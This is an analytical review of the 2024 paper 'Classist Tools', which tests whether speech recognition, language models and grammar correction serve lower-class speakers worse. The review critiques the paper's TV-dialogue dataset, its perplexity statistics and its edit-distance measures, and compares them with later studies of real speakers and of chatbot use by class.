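# "Classist Tools": Social Class and the Performance of Language Technology

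## The study's question and its speech data labelled by class

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Its products transcribe speech, predict the next word of a text and correct grammar. Researchers who test these products for fairness usually compare how well they work for men and women, or for Black and white speakers. They have paid much less attention to social class, although linguists have known for over half a century that it affects how people talk.

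In *Classist Tools* (2024), Amanda Cercas Curry, Giuseppe Attanasio, Zeerak Talat and Dirk Hovy asked whether NLP software works worse for speakers of lower social class. They took dialogue from films and television series, labelled each film or series by class, and ran speech recognition, language models and grammar correction on the dialogue. They concluded that it does, reporting performance gaps that they attributed to class alongside gaps by ethnicity and region, and they called on the field to take class into account.

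The paper has two versions by the same four people, though the conference proceedings index Cercas Curry under "Curry". In the March preprint of *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) wrote that NLP "disadvantages less-privileged socioeconomic groups". They softened this to "potentially disadvantaging" in the abstract of the version published in August at ACL, the field's main conference. In that version, they also added a sentence calling for validation with real speakers.

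Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's social and economic position, which researchers usually judge from education, income, occupation and wealth. Curry and colleagues use the term interchangeably with social class. A speech recogniser's input is sound alone, so class can affect its accuracy only through sociolects, which are language varieties typical of social groups, each with its own accent, vocabulary and grammar. The study therefore depends on sociolects existing and on the dialogue containing them.

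### Two older studies of class and speech

The classic evidence for the first point comes from three New York department stores. In *The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores*, William Labov described a test he ran in November 1962 at Saks Fifth Avenue, Macy's and S. Klein, which he had ranked from top to bottom by location, advertising, prices and working conditions. Posing as a customer, he asked staff the way to a department on the fourth floor. The answer, "Fourth floor", has two Rs that a New Yorker may pronounce or drop. He then said "Excuse me?" and usually heard the same words again, spoken more carefully. Once out of sight, he wrote down the pronunciations. He collected answers from 264 people in about six and a half hours. At Saks, 62% of them pronounced some or all of their Rs, compared with 51% at Macy's and 20% at S. Klein. Guy recounts in *Saks vs.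 Macys* that other linguists reinvestigated the pattern in 1986 and 2009.

Labov did not know what any of these people earned, so he used their store as a proxy for class. The proxy was imperfect because he ranked Saks above Macy's for its prestige, although he believed it paid lower wages. Curry and colleagues similarly use a television series as a proxy for class, but their design lacks safeguards that Labov's had. He kept to one line of work, had everyone say the same two words, made a separate record for each person (with sex, race and estimated age), and predicted the order of the stores in advance.

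The other founding study that Curry and colleagues cite is a 1960 paper by the British sociologist Basil Bernstein, reprinted in Bernstein (1971), *Class, Codes and Control*. He tested 61 London messenger boys and 45 pupils of a leading, exclusive English private school, all aged between 15 and 18. The groups differed by the equivalent of 8 to 10 IQ points on a non-verbal intelligence test and by 23 or 24 on a vocabulary test. Bernstein concluded that the classes learn different ways of using speech, and that the working-class way encourages description and discourages abstraction.

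In the preprint, Cercas Curry and colleagues summarise Bernstein's study as finding that working-class children had smaller vocabularies even after controlling for IQ. That is generous for a study that compared teenage boys from near the two ends of English society on one vocabulary test. Critics, including Labov, took Bernstein's larger claim to be that a deficit in working-class speech explained school failure, and largely discredited him for it. *Re-reading and rehabilitating Basil Bernstein* defends him against that reading. The argument in *Classist Tools* does not depend on a deficit, only on the classes choosing different words.

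### From 250 series to 19 titles

Curry and colleagues knew of no large, ethically recorded collection of speech labelled with the speakers' class, so they built one. They started from the 250 highest-rated television series on IMDb. Three annotators who knew the shows labelled the main characters' class, race, gender, dialect and location, and agreed on every label. The researchers kept only scripted series, because writers and actors control how the characters talk and no private individual's speech is involved. They excluded documentaries and cartoons. They also excluded science fiction and historical fiction, because such stories need not follow existing social structures or ways of speaking.

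Sixty-three series remained, 34 of them mostly about white men and 29 about a mixture of white men and women, so none centred on Black characters. Only three had mainly female characters, and none of those women were Black or lower-class. The authors could not separate class from race with this list, so they looked for additional titles to fill the gaps and then chose titles to represent each category. They ended with 17 series and the two *Trainspotting* films. They used the first season of most series, but the fourth season of *Fargo*, which has Black characters, and the first and third seasons of *The Wire*.

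The table below combines the label of each title with the number of utterances under each label, both as Curry and colleagues give them.

| Location label | Class label | Titles | Utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | Low | *Trailer Park Boys*, *The Sopranos*, *When They See Us*, *Pose* | 20,119 |
| USA | Low, middle | *Breaking Bad*, *The Wire*, *Fargo* | 22,947 |
| USA | Middle | *Big Little Lies* | 4,140 |
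| USA | Middle, upper | *Sex and the City*, *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* | 13,221 |
| USA | Upper | *Arrested Development* | 8,561 |
| England | Middle | *The IT Crowd* | 2,271 |
| England | Upper | *The Crown* | 1,515 |
| England | Upper, low | *Downton Abbey* | 5,214 |
| Rest of UK | Low | *Trainspotting*, *T2 Trainspotting*, *Derry Girls* | 3,929 |
| Rest of UK | Middle | *Shetland*, *Smother* | 1,238 |

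The last column adds up to 83,155. The abstract has 95,000, and the authors do not account for the missing 12,000 or so.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. The appendix labels *Trailer Park Boys* as American, but it is a Canadian series set in a trailer park in Dartmouth, Nova Scotia. This error matters because only one other title, *The Sopranos*, represents lower-class white Americans. *Smother* is labelled "Ireland (UK)", which could be right only for Northern Ireland, yet *Derry Girls*, which is set there, is labelled "Ireland (NE)". The selection rules exclude historical fiction, but *Downton Abbey* opens before the First World War and *The Crown* in the 1940s, and these two series supply every upper-class English voice in the data. Any difference between upper-class and middle-class English speech in this collection may therefore partly reflect the difference between period drama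 and a sitcom about an IT department.

The class labels also differ between the body of the paper and its appendix. The body describes *The Wire* as a show about mostly lower-class Black characters, *Fargo* as middle-class and Black, and *Breaking Bad* as middle-class and white. The appendix labels all three "low, middle" and lists the first two as both Black and white. *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* changes from "upper" to "middle, upper". These differences make the annotators' unanimity less reassuring, though none of the labels is absurd. *Breaking Bad*, for example, follows a chemistry teacher who makes drugs with a former pupil, and a single class for both would be hard to defend.

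### Fiction in place of real speakers

Curry and colleagues give two reasons for using fiction. Class is sensitive information, so collecting it from real people along with their speech creates a privacy risk that using fictional characters avoids. Scriptwriters also usually make a character's class clear, whereas researchers would have to ask about or infer a real person's class, which is hard to measure.

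An obvious objection is that actors are not the people they play. The authors reply that actors train to learn accents, that they chose highly rated, realistic shows to avoid caricature, and that linguists already use screen dialogue as data. They cite Paulo Quaglio's 2008 study, which found important similarities between television dialogue and real conversation. They also cite *The Wire*'s reputation for linguistic authenticity and reports that it mainly hired people from Baltimore, where it is set. To show that such data are now common, they cite a 2014 literature review by Anastasia Stamou, though its subtitle, "Sustaining the ideology of authenticity", suggests a more critical view of the practice.

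The published version adds that the dialogue need not replicate a sociolect exactly, only approximate it well. This is fair for a first study meant to prompt further research, but the resulting error could go in either direction. A writer who wants the audience to see at once that a character is poor may exaggerate the slang and dropped consonants, and the software would then do worse on the script than on real speech. A producer who wants viewers abroad to follow the plot may tone them down, with the opposite effect. We can't determine from a show's good reviews which of these happened.

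The study's starting list had no series about lower-class women, Latino characters, non-white Britons or upper-class Britons from outside England, and most of its series about Black Americans revolved around the drug trade. Because of these gaps, the study did not analyse gender.

### Class and title

The class labels apply to titles rather than to individual speakers, which is a harder problem than the acting. The authors tried to sort the utterances by character but could not do it reliably across episodes, so they measured everything over the whole cast. They expect that labelling each character would have strengthened their results, because most shows stick to one social stratum and the occasional character from another only adds noise. This is plausible for those shows, but it does not apply to *Downton Abbey*, which deliberately puts servants and aristocrats in the same house and is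 labelled simply "upper, low".

Sorting the lines by character also leaves class confounded with title. Among the American titles with only white characters, *Arrested Development* is the whole upper class, *Sex and the City* the whole middle-to-upper class, *Big Little Lies* the whole middle class and *Breaking Bad* the whole low-to-middle class. For Black characters, *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* is the only title above the lower class. Comparing the white upper class with the white middle class therefore means comparing one sitcom with one drama. The two differ in pace, subject, sound mixing and the habits of their writers. Any of these differences could change a speech recogniser's error rate or make a sentence harder for a language model to predict, and the effect could happen to match the hypothesis.

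More dialogue from the same titles would not solve this problem. Eight thousand lines of *Arrested Development* still come from one show, so for a question about class the effective sample size is closer to 19 titles than to 95,000 lines. Several titles for each combination of race and class would help, because the quirks of individual titles could then cancel out.

It is also uncertain how well listeners can hear a person's class. The preprint defends labels assigned by observers on the grounds that they correlate closely with what people report about themselves, but the study it cites, by Melanie Weirich and Adrian Simpson, is about gender. There is less evidence for class. In *Crowdsourced Participants’ Accuracy at Identifying the Social Class of Speakers*, Cole (2022) had five volunteers, one each in England, Scotland, the United States, Canada and South Africa, listen to young people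 from South East England. Each clip lasted about ten seconds and contained the same words from the story of Chicken Little. The listeners chose each speaker's class from six options. Their choice matched the class the speaker had reported in 32 of 146 judgements (21.9%), which is not significantly better than the one in six expected from guessing.

When the six options were merged into working, middle and upper, accuracy rose to 47.3%, which Cole found to be better than chance. But a listener who answered "middle" every time would have scored 55%, because the speakers in 80 of the 146 judgements described themselves as middle-class. In an earlier study by Cole that used recordings from the same project, volunteers identified ethnicity with 80.7% accuracy.

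Five listeners are very few, and one of them made 67 of the judgements. The annotators of *Classist Tools* knew the characters' homes and jobs as well as their voices, so Cole's result is no evidence that they mislabelled anybody. It does suggest that accent alone is a weak signal of class, at least to human listeners in this region. Cole gave every speaker the same sentence, which removed differences in vocabulary and grammar, and those differences may signal class more strongly.

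### The lexical check

Before testing the tools, Curry and colleagues analysed the wording of their dialogue. They broadly followed a 2016 study of Twitter users by Lucie Flekova and colleagues, which found that word use predicted income better than it predicted age. For each turn of dialogue, Curry and colleagues computed about twenty features, including its length, the share of long words, six readability scores, the proportions of nouns, verbs and pronouns, and the number of abstract words. They then used these features to predict the class label with logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting categories.

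They scored it by macro-F1. For a single label, F1 combines the share of the model's guesses of that label that are right with the share of the true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one, and a perfect model scores 1. In the table above, the most common label is "low", with 29% of the utterances. A model that always guesses "low" finds all the true cases but is right only 29% of the time, for an F1 of about 0.45. The other five labels score zero, so the average over all six is 0.07, which is the baseline they report. Their features reached 0.16, which they call only slightly better.

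A separate results table gives 0.290 for the same kind of features, and the paper does not reconcile the two numbers. By either number, the measures that had worked on Twitter barely pick up class in this dialogue. The paper offers two possible explanations: features designed for written text do not suit speech, or the dataset does not capture the linguistic differences between classes.

The researchers also tried a cruder representation, TF-IDF, which counts the words and two-word phrases in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection. A regression on these counts scored 0.524, and one on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning) scored 0.454. Adding the first set of features to the word counts lowered the score to 0.290, the same score those features had produced alone. This seems more likely to result from a fault in how the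 two sets were combined than from a property of the language.

In the preprint, Cercas Curry and colleagues took the 0.524 as a sign of linguistic differences between the classes that the earlier measures had missed. But the model may have learned to recognise the shows instead. The words that are frequent in one series and rare elsewhere are mostly the names of its characters, followed by its places and recurring subjects. Every line of *The Sopranos* is labelled "low", so the model could classify a line correctly from a character's name without having learned anything about how lower-class people talk.

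*Downton Abbey* is the only title labelled "upper, low", so a model cannot be trained on that label in one title and tested on it in another. The other five labels each cover at least two titles, so for those one could train the model on all titles but one and test whether it recognises the class of the omitted title, preferably with the names removed. Curry and colleagues do not report such a test.

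## How three kinds of language tool performed, by class

The models Curry and colleagues tested all date from 2023 or earlier. The researchers checked speech recognition against the subtitles, which served as the correct answers. They had no correct answers for the language models or grammar correction, so they measured how far each line departs from the English the software treats as normal. This may predict how well the software would serve the speaker, but it does not measure how often the software fails.

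### Speech recognition

Researchers usually score automatic speech recognition (ASR) by word error rate (WER), which compares the software's transcript with a reference text:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the reference text

If a character says "So, I'm off the skag" and the transcript reads "So I'm off the bag", one word in five is wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 20%.

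The researchers tested Wav2Vec2, its multilingual relative XLS-R, and the medium-sized version of OpenAI's Whisper. They took their reference texts from OpenSubtitles, a public collection of subtitles. The subtitle time stamps often did not match those in the transcripts, so the researchers joined all the lines of an episode or film into one string and computed a single word error rate (WER) for it.

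Among the American titles, errors fell as class rose, and they were lower for shows with mostly white characters. Both patterns were stronger for Wav2Vec2 than for Whisper. This fits the hypothesis, but it is hard to judge how well, because the paper presents the error rates only in charts and reports no significance test for this part. The charts also omit XLS-R and the British titles.

The number of episodes in each group is also unclear. The dataset summary lists 13 episodes for the four lower-class American titles, but the first season of *The Sopranos* alone has 13.

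The subtitles are a bigger concern. Curry and colleagues checked a random sample by hand and then assumed that the subtitles were accurate, but subtitlers often shorten what people say so that viewers can keep up. *The MGB-2 Challenge* (2016) compared Al Jazeera's transcripts of its Arabic programmes with verbatim versions and found rephrasing, missing repetitions, summaries of overlapping speech, and a WER of about 5% between the two. Software that transcribed every word correctly would therefore still have had a WER of about 5% against those transcripts. An error of that size matters if it differs between titles, and subtitlers have more to cut in a show whose characters talk fast and interrupt each other.

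Spelling could also widen the measured gap between classes. In a line from *Trailer Park Boys* quoted in the paper, the subtitle has "sayin'". Software that writes "saying" has recognised the word, but the difference counts as an error in the WER unless the researchers standardise the spelling first, and they describe no such step for this test. Subtitlers mostly use spellings like "sayin'" for characters whose speech is not standard.

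These problems may partly explain why the trends were weaker for Whisper. It was trained on transcripts collected from the web, and it tends to leave out hesitations and repetitions, as subtitles do. It may also recognize unfamiliar accents better.

Soundtracks also differ by show. Saz, Doulaty and colleagues (2015), in *The 2015 Sheffield System for Transcription of Multi-Genre Broadcast Media*, tested their software on 47 BBC programmes. One version had a word error rate (WER) of 16% on news, 46% on comedy and 49% on drama. Another did better on drama (42%) than on comedy (45%). The researchers noted that music, applause and laughter make it harder for software to detect speech.

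Those percentages are long out of date, but the reversal matters because the comparison of the white American upper and middle classes rests on one sitcom and one drama, and the software can affect which of the two produces more errors. Later studies avoid most of these problems by using recordings of real people.

### Language models

A language model estimates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of one. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model. If a text has n tokens, and the model gave them the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

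Perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n]

A model that gives every token a probability of 1 in 200 has a perplexity of 200, as if it were guessing among 200 equally likely tokens each time.

Curry and colleagues treat high perplexity as a sign that a model will work less well for the speaker. They rely on *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022), which tested many wordings of the same instruction and found that models mostly did better with those that had lower perplexity. When OPT-175B, a large model from Meta, sorted news articles by topic using 108 wordings, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77. There were exceptions, such as film review classification, where the same model's correlation was slightly positive (0.14).

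This supports a narrower claim than *Classist Tools* needs. Gonen and colleagues compared fluent wordings of the same task. For a task about judging grammar, the five wordings with the highest perplexity ranged only from 24.9 to 25.8. Curry and colleagues compared lines about entirely different things, with average perplexities in the hundreds. Neither study tested whether a chatbot gives worse answers to people whose sociolect raises the perplexity of their sentences.

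The researchers measured perplexity with Llama 2, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, a chat model fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. They first lowercased the text, removed numbers and punctuation, and dropped lines of fewer than five tokens. The table shows the mean perplexity for each class label, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Class label | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 294.6 (690.4) | 415.6 (989.1) | 189.8 (361.8) |
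| Low, middle | 442.8 (911.3) | 649.5 (1,441.8) | 265.1 (477.4) |
| Middle | 252.7 (536.9) | 353.7 (822.6) | 177.9 (398.6) |
| Middle, upper | 241.9 (683.3) | 332.2 (999.1) | 164.8 (450.4) |
| Upper | 288.3 (694.0) | 399.9 (1,063.9) | 190.5 (371.0) |
| Upper, low | 282.8 (575.8) | 385.3 (876.1) | 190.7 (359.0) |

If perplexity fell steadily as class rose, each column would fall from "low" to "upper". Instead it peaks at "low, middle", drops until "middle, upper" and then rises again. For Llama 2, the upper-class mean is slightly above the lower-class one. Curry and colleagues call the differences by class alone small, and say that a clearer picture emerges once they split the American titles by race:

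| Class label | Black characters | White characters |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 328.8 | 275.3 |
| Low, middle | – | 342.9 |
| Middle | – | 229.3 |
| Middle, upper | 259.7 | 205.6 |
| Upper | – | 302.1 |

The paper does not name the model behind these numbers, but it must be Mistral. Only *Sex and the City* and *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* are labeled "middle, upper", so the mean for that label must lie between 205.6 and 259.7, and only Mistral's mean falls in that range.

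"Classist Tools" concludes from this breakdown that "lower SES leads to higher perplexity". Both numbers for Black characters fit that conclusion, as do most of those for white characters. The exception is the upper class, whose mean of 302.1 is higher than the lower class's 275.3. That mean comes entirely from *Arrested Development*, a comedy full of wordplay. It is 96 points above the figure for *Sex and the City*, the title closest to it in class, while the gap between the white lower and middle classes is only 46. Differences between individual titles can thus be larger than the class differences the study was meant to find.

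The breakdown by race also has no row for *The Wire* and *Fargo*, which have both Black and white characters. The white "low, middle" number presumably comes from *Breaking Bad* alone. It is about 100 points below the overall mean for that label, so the lines from *The Wire* and *Fargo* must average more than 443. The breakdown therefore leaves out the titles that were hardest for Mistral to predict.

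Curry and colleagues report a similar link between class and perplexity for the British titles, again in a chart. They found no significant difference between British and American titles, which contradicts their introduction's claim that geographic variety is associated with performance "across all tasks".

Some of the variation between titles may come from the length of the lines. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used an older model, GPT-2, to measure the perplexity of good Wikipedia articles. Short passages tended to have much higher perplexity than long ones, so a series with short lines could score higher than one with long speeches, whatever the characters' class. In the same study, removing all punctuation, as Curry and colleagues did, raised the mean perplexity from 169 to 690.

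A rare word also raises perplexity more in a short line. If a model gives each token in a five-token line a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If one of those tokens is instead a name with a probability of 1 in a million, the perplexity rises to 174. In a fifty-token line, the same change would raise it only to 25. Slang can have this effect, but so can a character's surname or a legal term.

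Comparing a line of dialogue with its translation into standard English would help to separate these causes. One could calculate how much of the difference in perplexity comes from a few key words, as *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) does with pairs of prompts that differ only in such words.

### Effect sizes and significance tests

Of the three models, Mistral's published numbers match the claim most clearly. Its mean perplexity is 52.7 points higher for "low" than for "middle, upper". The standard deviation in both groups is nearly 690, so the difference is about 0.08 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that statisticians conventionally call a small effect. If perplexity followed a bell curve in both groups, a random lower-class line would have higher perplexity than a random middle-to-upper-class one about 52% of the time.

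The perplexity values are heavily skewed, which makes the means hard to interpret. Perplexity can't fall below 1, yet for Mistral and Zephyr the standard deviation is more than twice the mean in every class. This can only happen if most lines have fairly low values and a few have extremely high ones, and those few can shift the mean of a whole class. The typical difference between classes could also be larger than the means suggest. If the values followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, Mistral's median would be about 116 for "low" and 81 for "middle, upper". Medians, or means of the logarithm of perplexity, would have been more informative.

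Curry and colleagues tested the differences with one-tailed t-tests. A t-test divides the difference between two means by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance. In large samples, a result (t) above about 1.6 is significant at the 5% level. The paper reports that Mistral had significantly higher perplexity for the "low" and "low, middle" groups than for the "middle" and "middle, upper" groups (p < 0.05). It reports that Zephyr had higher perplexity for lower classes than for the middle class (p < 0.05), and than for the middle-to-upper and upper classes (p < 0.01). It reports no significant class difference for Llama 2. Because Zephyr is a further-trained Mistral, its results do not independently confirm Mistral's.

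The Zephyr result comparing the low and upper classes does not follow from the published means. The means differ by 15.8 points, with a standard error of about 12.4 counting every line in the dataset, which gives a t of about 1.3 and a p of about 0.10. Dropping the short lines would shrink the sample and lower t further if the means and spreads stayed as published.

The authors may have tested a different set of lines, since they write that the differences are significant "particularly for white speakers" without fully specifying the subset. They may also use "lower classes" to mean "low" and "low, middle" together, in which case the high perplexity of the "low, middle" titles could produce the result. For Mistral, by contrast, the reported significance is weaker than the published means imply. The means for "low" and "middle, upper" give a t of about 7, which would make p far smaller than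 0.01, but the authors report only p < 0.05. They may have compared episodes rather than lines, but they don't say which.

If they did compare lines, the results are less certain than the tests suggest. A t-test treats every observation as independent, but lines from one series share writers, characters and subjects. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in language model tests with several questions about one passage. Clustered standard errors correct for this by accounting for how similar the scores within each group are. If the scores in a group are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as a single observation. For one reading test, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one.

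*Classist Tools* has far fewer groups than that reading test, and most of them contain thousands of lines, so even a slight similarity within titles has a large effect. In Mistral's comparison of "low" (seven titles) with "middle, upper" (two titles), t falls from about 7 to about 1, which is not significant, if just 1% of the variation in perplexity lies between titles rather than within them. An assumption of 1% is not extreme, since it implies that the averages of titles in the same class vary with a standard deviation of about 69 points, and the two "middle, upper" series are 54 points apart. Comparing episodes would reduce the problem but not remove it, because episodes of the same series also resemble each other.

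### Grammar correction

For grammatical error correction, Curry and colleagues chose the four most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, because these would reach the most users. They measured edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn each subtitle into its corrected version. The table shows the mean edit distance by class and the share of all sentences that each model changed.

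| Class label | T5 | CoEdit | Flan-T5 | Gramformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.46 | 1.96 | 6.42 | 2.19 |
| Low, middle | 2.59 | 2.14 | 12.05 | 1.55 |
| Middle | 2.07 | 1.79 | 6.12 | 1.65 |
| Middle, upper | 2.87 | 1.94 | 7.95 | 2.09 |
| Upper | 1.12 | 1.21 | 5.52 | 0.81 |
| Sentences changed | 19.8% | 35.9% | 66.4% | 19.1% |

All four models make the fewest changes, on average, to upper-class lines, and T5 and Gramformer make less than half as many as they do to lower-class lines. This is the most consistent class difference in the published tables. There is no steady trend among the other classes. T5 makes the most changes to middle-to-upper-class lines, and only Gramformer makes the most to lower-class lines. Longer lines give a model more to change, and the authors do not adjust for length. They conclude that most of the models show little difference between classes.

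"Classist Tools" also compares how often the models change a line at all, and reports "a clear pattern" that they correct lower-class speech more frequently. The evidence is a chart described as showing the count of corrected lines for each class. A count would be misleading, because the lower-class titles supply far more lines. In the dataset summary, 57% of the lines are labeled "low" or "low, middle", and only 12% are labeled "upper". If T5 corrected 19.8% of the lines in every class, it would still correct about 4,750 lower-class lines and only 1,990 upper-class ones.

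Supporting the claim would require the proportion of lines corrected within each class. "Classist Tools" gives proportions for its comparison of British and American titles, and finds that the models correct British lines slightly more often. If the class chart also shows proportions, even though the paper describes it differently, the claim may well be right.

The paper's examples of corrections, all made by T5, are more informative than the averages. In *Trainspotting*, a character says "So, I'm off the skag", meaning he has given up heroin. T5 changes this to "So, I'm off the grid", which is good English but has a different meaning, so a user who accepted the correction would be worse off.

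In another example, from *The Crown*, T5 changes "are" to "is" in "what a bunch of ice-veined monsters my family are". The original is also correct, since British English allows a plural verb after "family". The speaker is upper-class, and the correction imposes a rule more typical of American English, so it is evidence of regional rather than class bias.

Edit distance cannot distinguish such changes from useful ones. Replacing "skag" with "grid" adds about as much to the distance as fixing a real mistake. A person who wants to write standard English may also welcome many of the corrections. To test whether these tools serve lower-class users worse, people would have to judge, for each class, how many corrections were wrong or changed the meaning.

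## Evidence from real speakers and newer models

Research on real people, which *Classist Tools* called for, has examined whether social classes use language tools differently, whether the tools work worse for some classes, and whether language models imitate the writing of some classes better than that of others. These are separate questions, and evidence on one is of little help in answering the others. For example, a retired cleaner may never use a chatbot because she has no need for one, even if it would answer her well.

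### Speech recognition with real speakers

The best-known study of unequal speech recognition, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), concerns race. It compared how well software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft transcribed interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The researchers matched the clips by length and by the speakers' age and gender, and scored the output against expert human transcripts. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that it comes from pronunciation rather than wording.

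Those products are long out of date, but the study also measured perplexity, which bears directly on *Classist Tools*. GPT-2's average perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' clips and 55 for the white speakers', so the recognisers made more mistakes on the speech whose wording was easier to predict. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the lower perplexity partly to vocabulary, since the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280). But when they compared single phrases with their standard equivalents, the standard versions had lower perplexity. For example, "he's a pastor" had a perplexity of 67, while "he a pastor" had 305. A group's average perplexity can therefore hide a penalty on its grammar, and Curry and colleagues had only averages.

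For class, the nearest equivalent is Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset described in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024). It contains about 26,500 voice commands recorded by 593 paid speakers in the United States, who reported their age, gender, ethnicity and income. The paper lists income as "geographic variation". In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) later ran the same recordings through nine recognisers, five of which use a large language model to write the transcript.

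The table shows WER (%) by yearly income for some of these systems. The first four rows come from Veliche and colleagues and the rest from Ginjala and colleagues.

| Recogniser | Up to $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | Over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video model, 29,800 hours of training audio | 8.7 | 10.1 | 7.0 |
| Video model, over 2 million hours | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Whisper small | 7.7 | 10.9 | 5.6 |
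| Whisper large-v2 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Wav2Vec2-large | 30.9 | 34.4 | 30.5 |
| Whisper small | 10.6 | 13.8 | 6.4 |
| Whisper medium | 8.8 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.2 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 8.0 | 8.6 | 5.1 |

The two studies ran 13 such tests, and the highest earners had the lowest error rate in all of them. But the middle band, rather than the lowest, had the highest error rate in 11, so the recognisers' performance did not simply get worse as income fell.

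Only 41 of the speakers earned over $100,000, so a few people who speak very clearly could account for much of that group's lead. Veliche and colleagues therefore also ran a regression that allows for differences between individual speakers, using the second model in the table. It put the middle band's errors 20% above the lowest band's, although the middle band's raw error rate was lower, and it put the top band's errors 28% below the middle band's. Both differences were significant. The difference between the lowest and highest bands, the one that matters most here, was not. (The ratio printed for that pair, 1.14, also conflicts with the other two, which imply about 0.86. The paper may have it upside down.)

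Race and gender may explain part of the income pattern, because the regression considered one characteristic at a time. In the same study, Whisper small had a word error rate of 17.0% for Black speakers and 4.5% for white speakers, and of 13.3% for men and 5.2% for women. These gaps are much wider than those between income bands, so an uneven spread of Black men across the bands could produce an income difference by itself. Recording conditions could also matter. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), a re-analysis of Fair-Speech, removes the noisiest recordings and compares only groups with a minimum number of speakers.

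According to the dataset's creators, Fair-Speech speakers made up their own commands in response to broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song. Ginjala and colleagues write instead that everyone read the same sentences, which would rule out vocabulary as an explanation. The two teams also report very different results for what should be the same model, Whisper small, whose WER for white speakers is 4.5% in one study and 10.5% in the other. The reference transcripts spell out numbers and keep repeated words, so the teams may have standardised the text differently before scoring it. The six-point difference in WER is larger than the gap between the lowest and highest earners for any system in either study.

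*Classist Tools* found a stronger class trend for Wav2Vec2, but that pattern does not reappear on Fair-Speech. Wav2Vec2 did almost equally badly there for the lowest and highest earners, while Whisper medium made nearly twice as many errors for the lowest earners as for the highest.

Income bands don't describe how people talk. *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) comes closer to the sociolects that *Classist Tools* was meant to capture. Serditova and Tang ran Rev AI, a commercial recogniser, on interviews with 83 people from the Newcastle area in north-east England, and traced 3,005 errors to particular features of the local dialect. About 61% of these errors came from pronunciation and 20% from vocabulary. Rev AI transcribed "wor lass gans" ("our girl goes") as "we were asking", and "me own" as "New Orleans".

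Of these errors, 25.5% were in the speech of working-class people and 19.3% in the speech of middle-class people. These are shares of the total rather than error rates, so they depend on how many people were in each group and how much they said, which the paper does not report. Most of the other errors were in the speech of students (28.4%) and retired people (18.4%), who could belong to any class. Dialect grammar accounted for a larger share of the errors for working-class speakers (12%) than for middle-class speakers (7%), as expected if working-class speakers used more of it.

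In regressions that also included age, gender and audio quality, socioeconomic status did not significantly predict the number of errors. Serditova and Tang suggest that uneven group sizes may have made a real difference hard to detect, and that class distinctions may be weaker in a mostly working-class city. Their study explains in detail how dialect leads to errors, but it does not settle whether working-class people in Newcastle get worse transcripts than middle-class residents.

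Newer recognisers make fewer errors overall, but this does not guarantee that the gaps will close. The most accurate system that Ginjala and colleagues tested, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Both rates are far below the 2020 figures, which came from different recordings, but the ratio between them is about three to one instead of two to one.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues examined whether the gap between accents changed across 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight sets of recordings, they compared a standard American or southern English accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of them. In one set, the WER for English speakers whose first language is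 Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda, rose by 65 points from one model to the next. The study did not measure class, and most of the accents were those of second-language speakers. Still, the results suggest that general progress may not remove a class gap, if there is one.

A much larger test would be possible in India, where the *VAANI* (2026) project has enrolled 158,441 speakers and collected their self-reported SES.

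### How people of different classes use chatbots

*The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 chatbot users, nearly all from the United Kingdom and the United States. Cercas Curry and Hovy had earlier co-written *Classist Tools*. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They placed themselves on the MacArthur scale, a ten-rung ladder of social standing. The researchers counted rungs 1 to 3 as low, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper. They also collected 6,482 prompts that the participants had previously given to chatbots.

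Upper-class participants used chatbots more often, and low-class participants less. The paper calls this a strong association because its p-value is below 0.001, but a p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no association, not how strong the association is. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), can be calculated from the published chi-squared statistic of 67.79 for 997 people:

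V = √(67.79 ÷ (997 × 2)) ≈ 0.18

That association is modest. The middle and upper classes also used chatbots more for work, study, writing and coding, while the low class used them more for entertainment, general conversation and brainstorming. The tests do not adjust for age or occupation, though people with desk jobs have more reason to ask for help with tasks such as spreadsheets.

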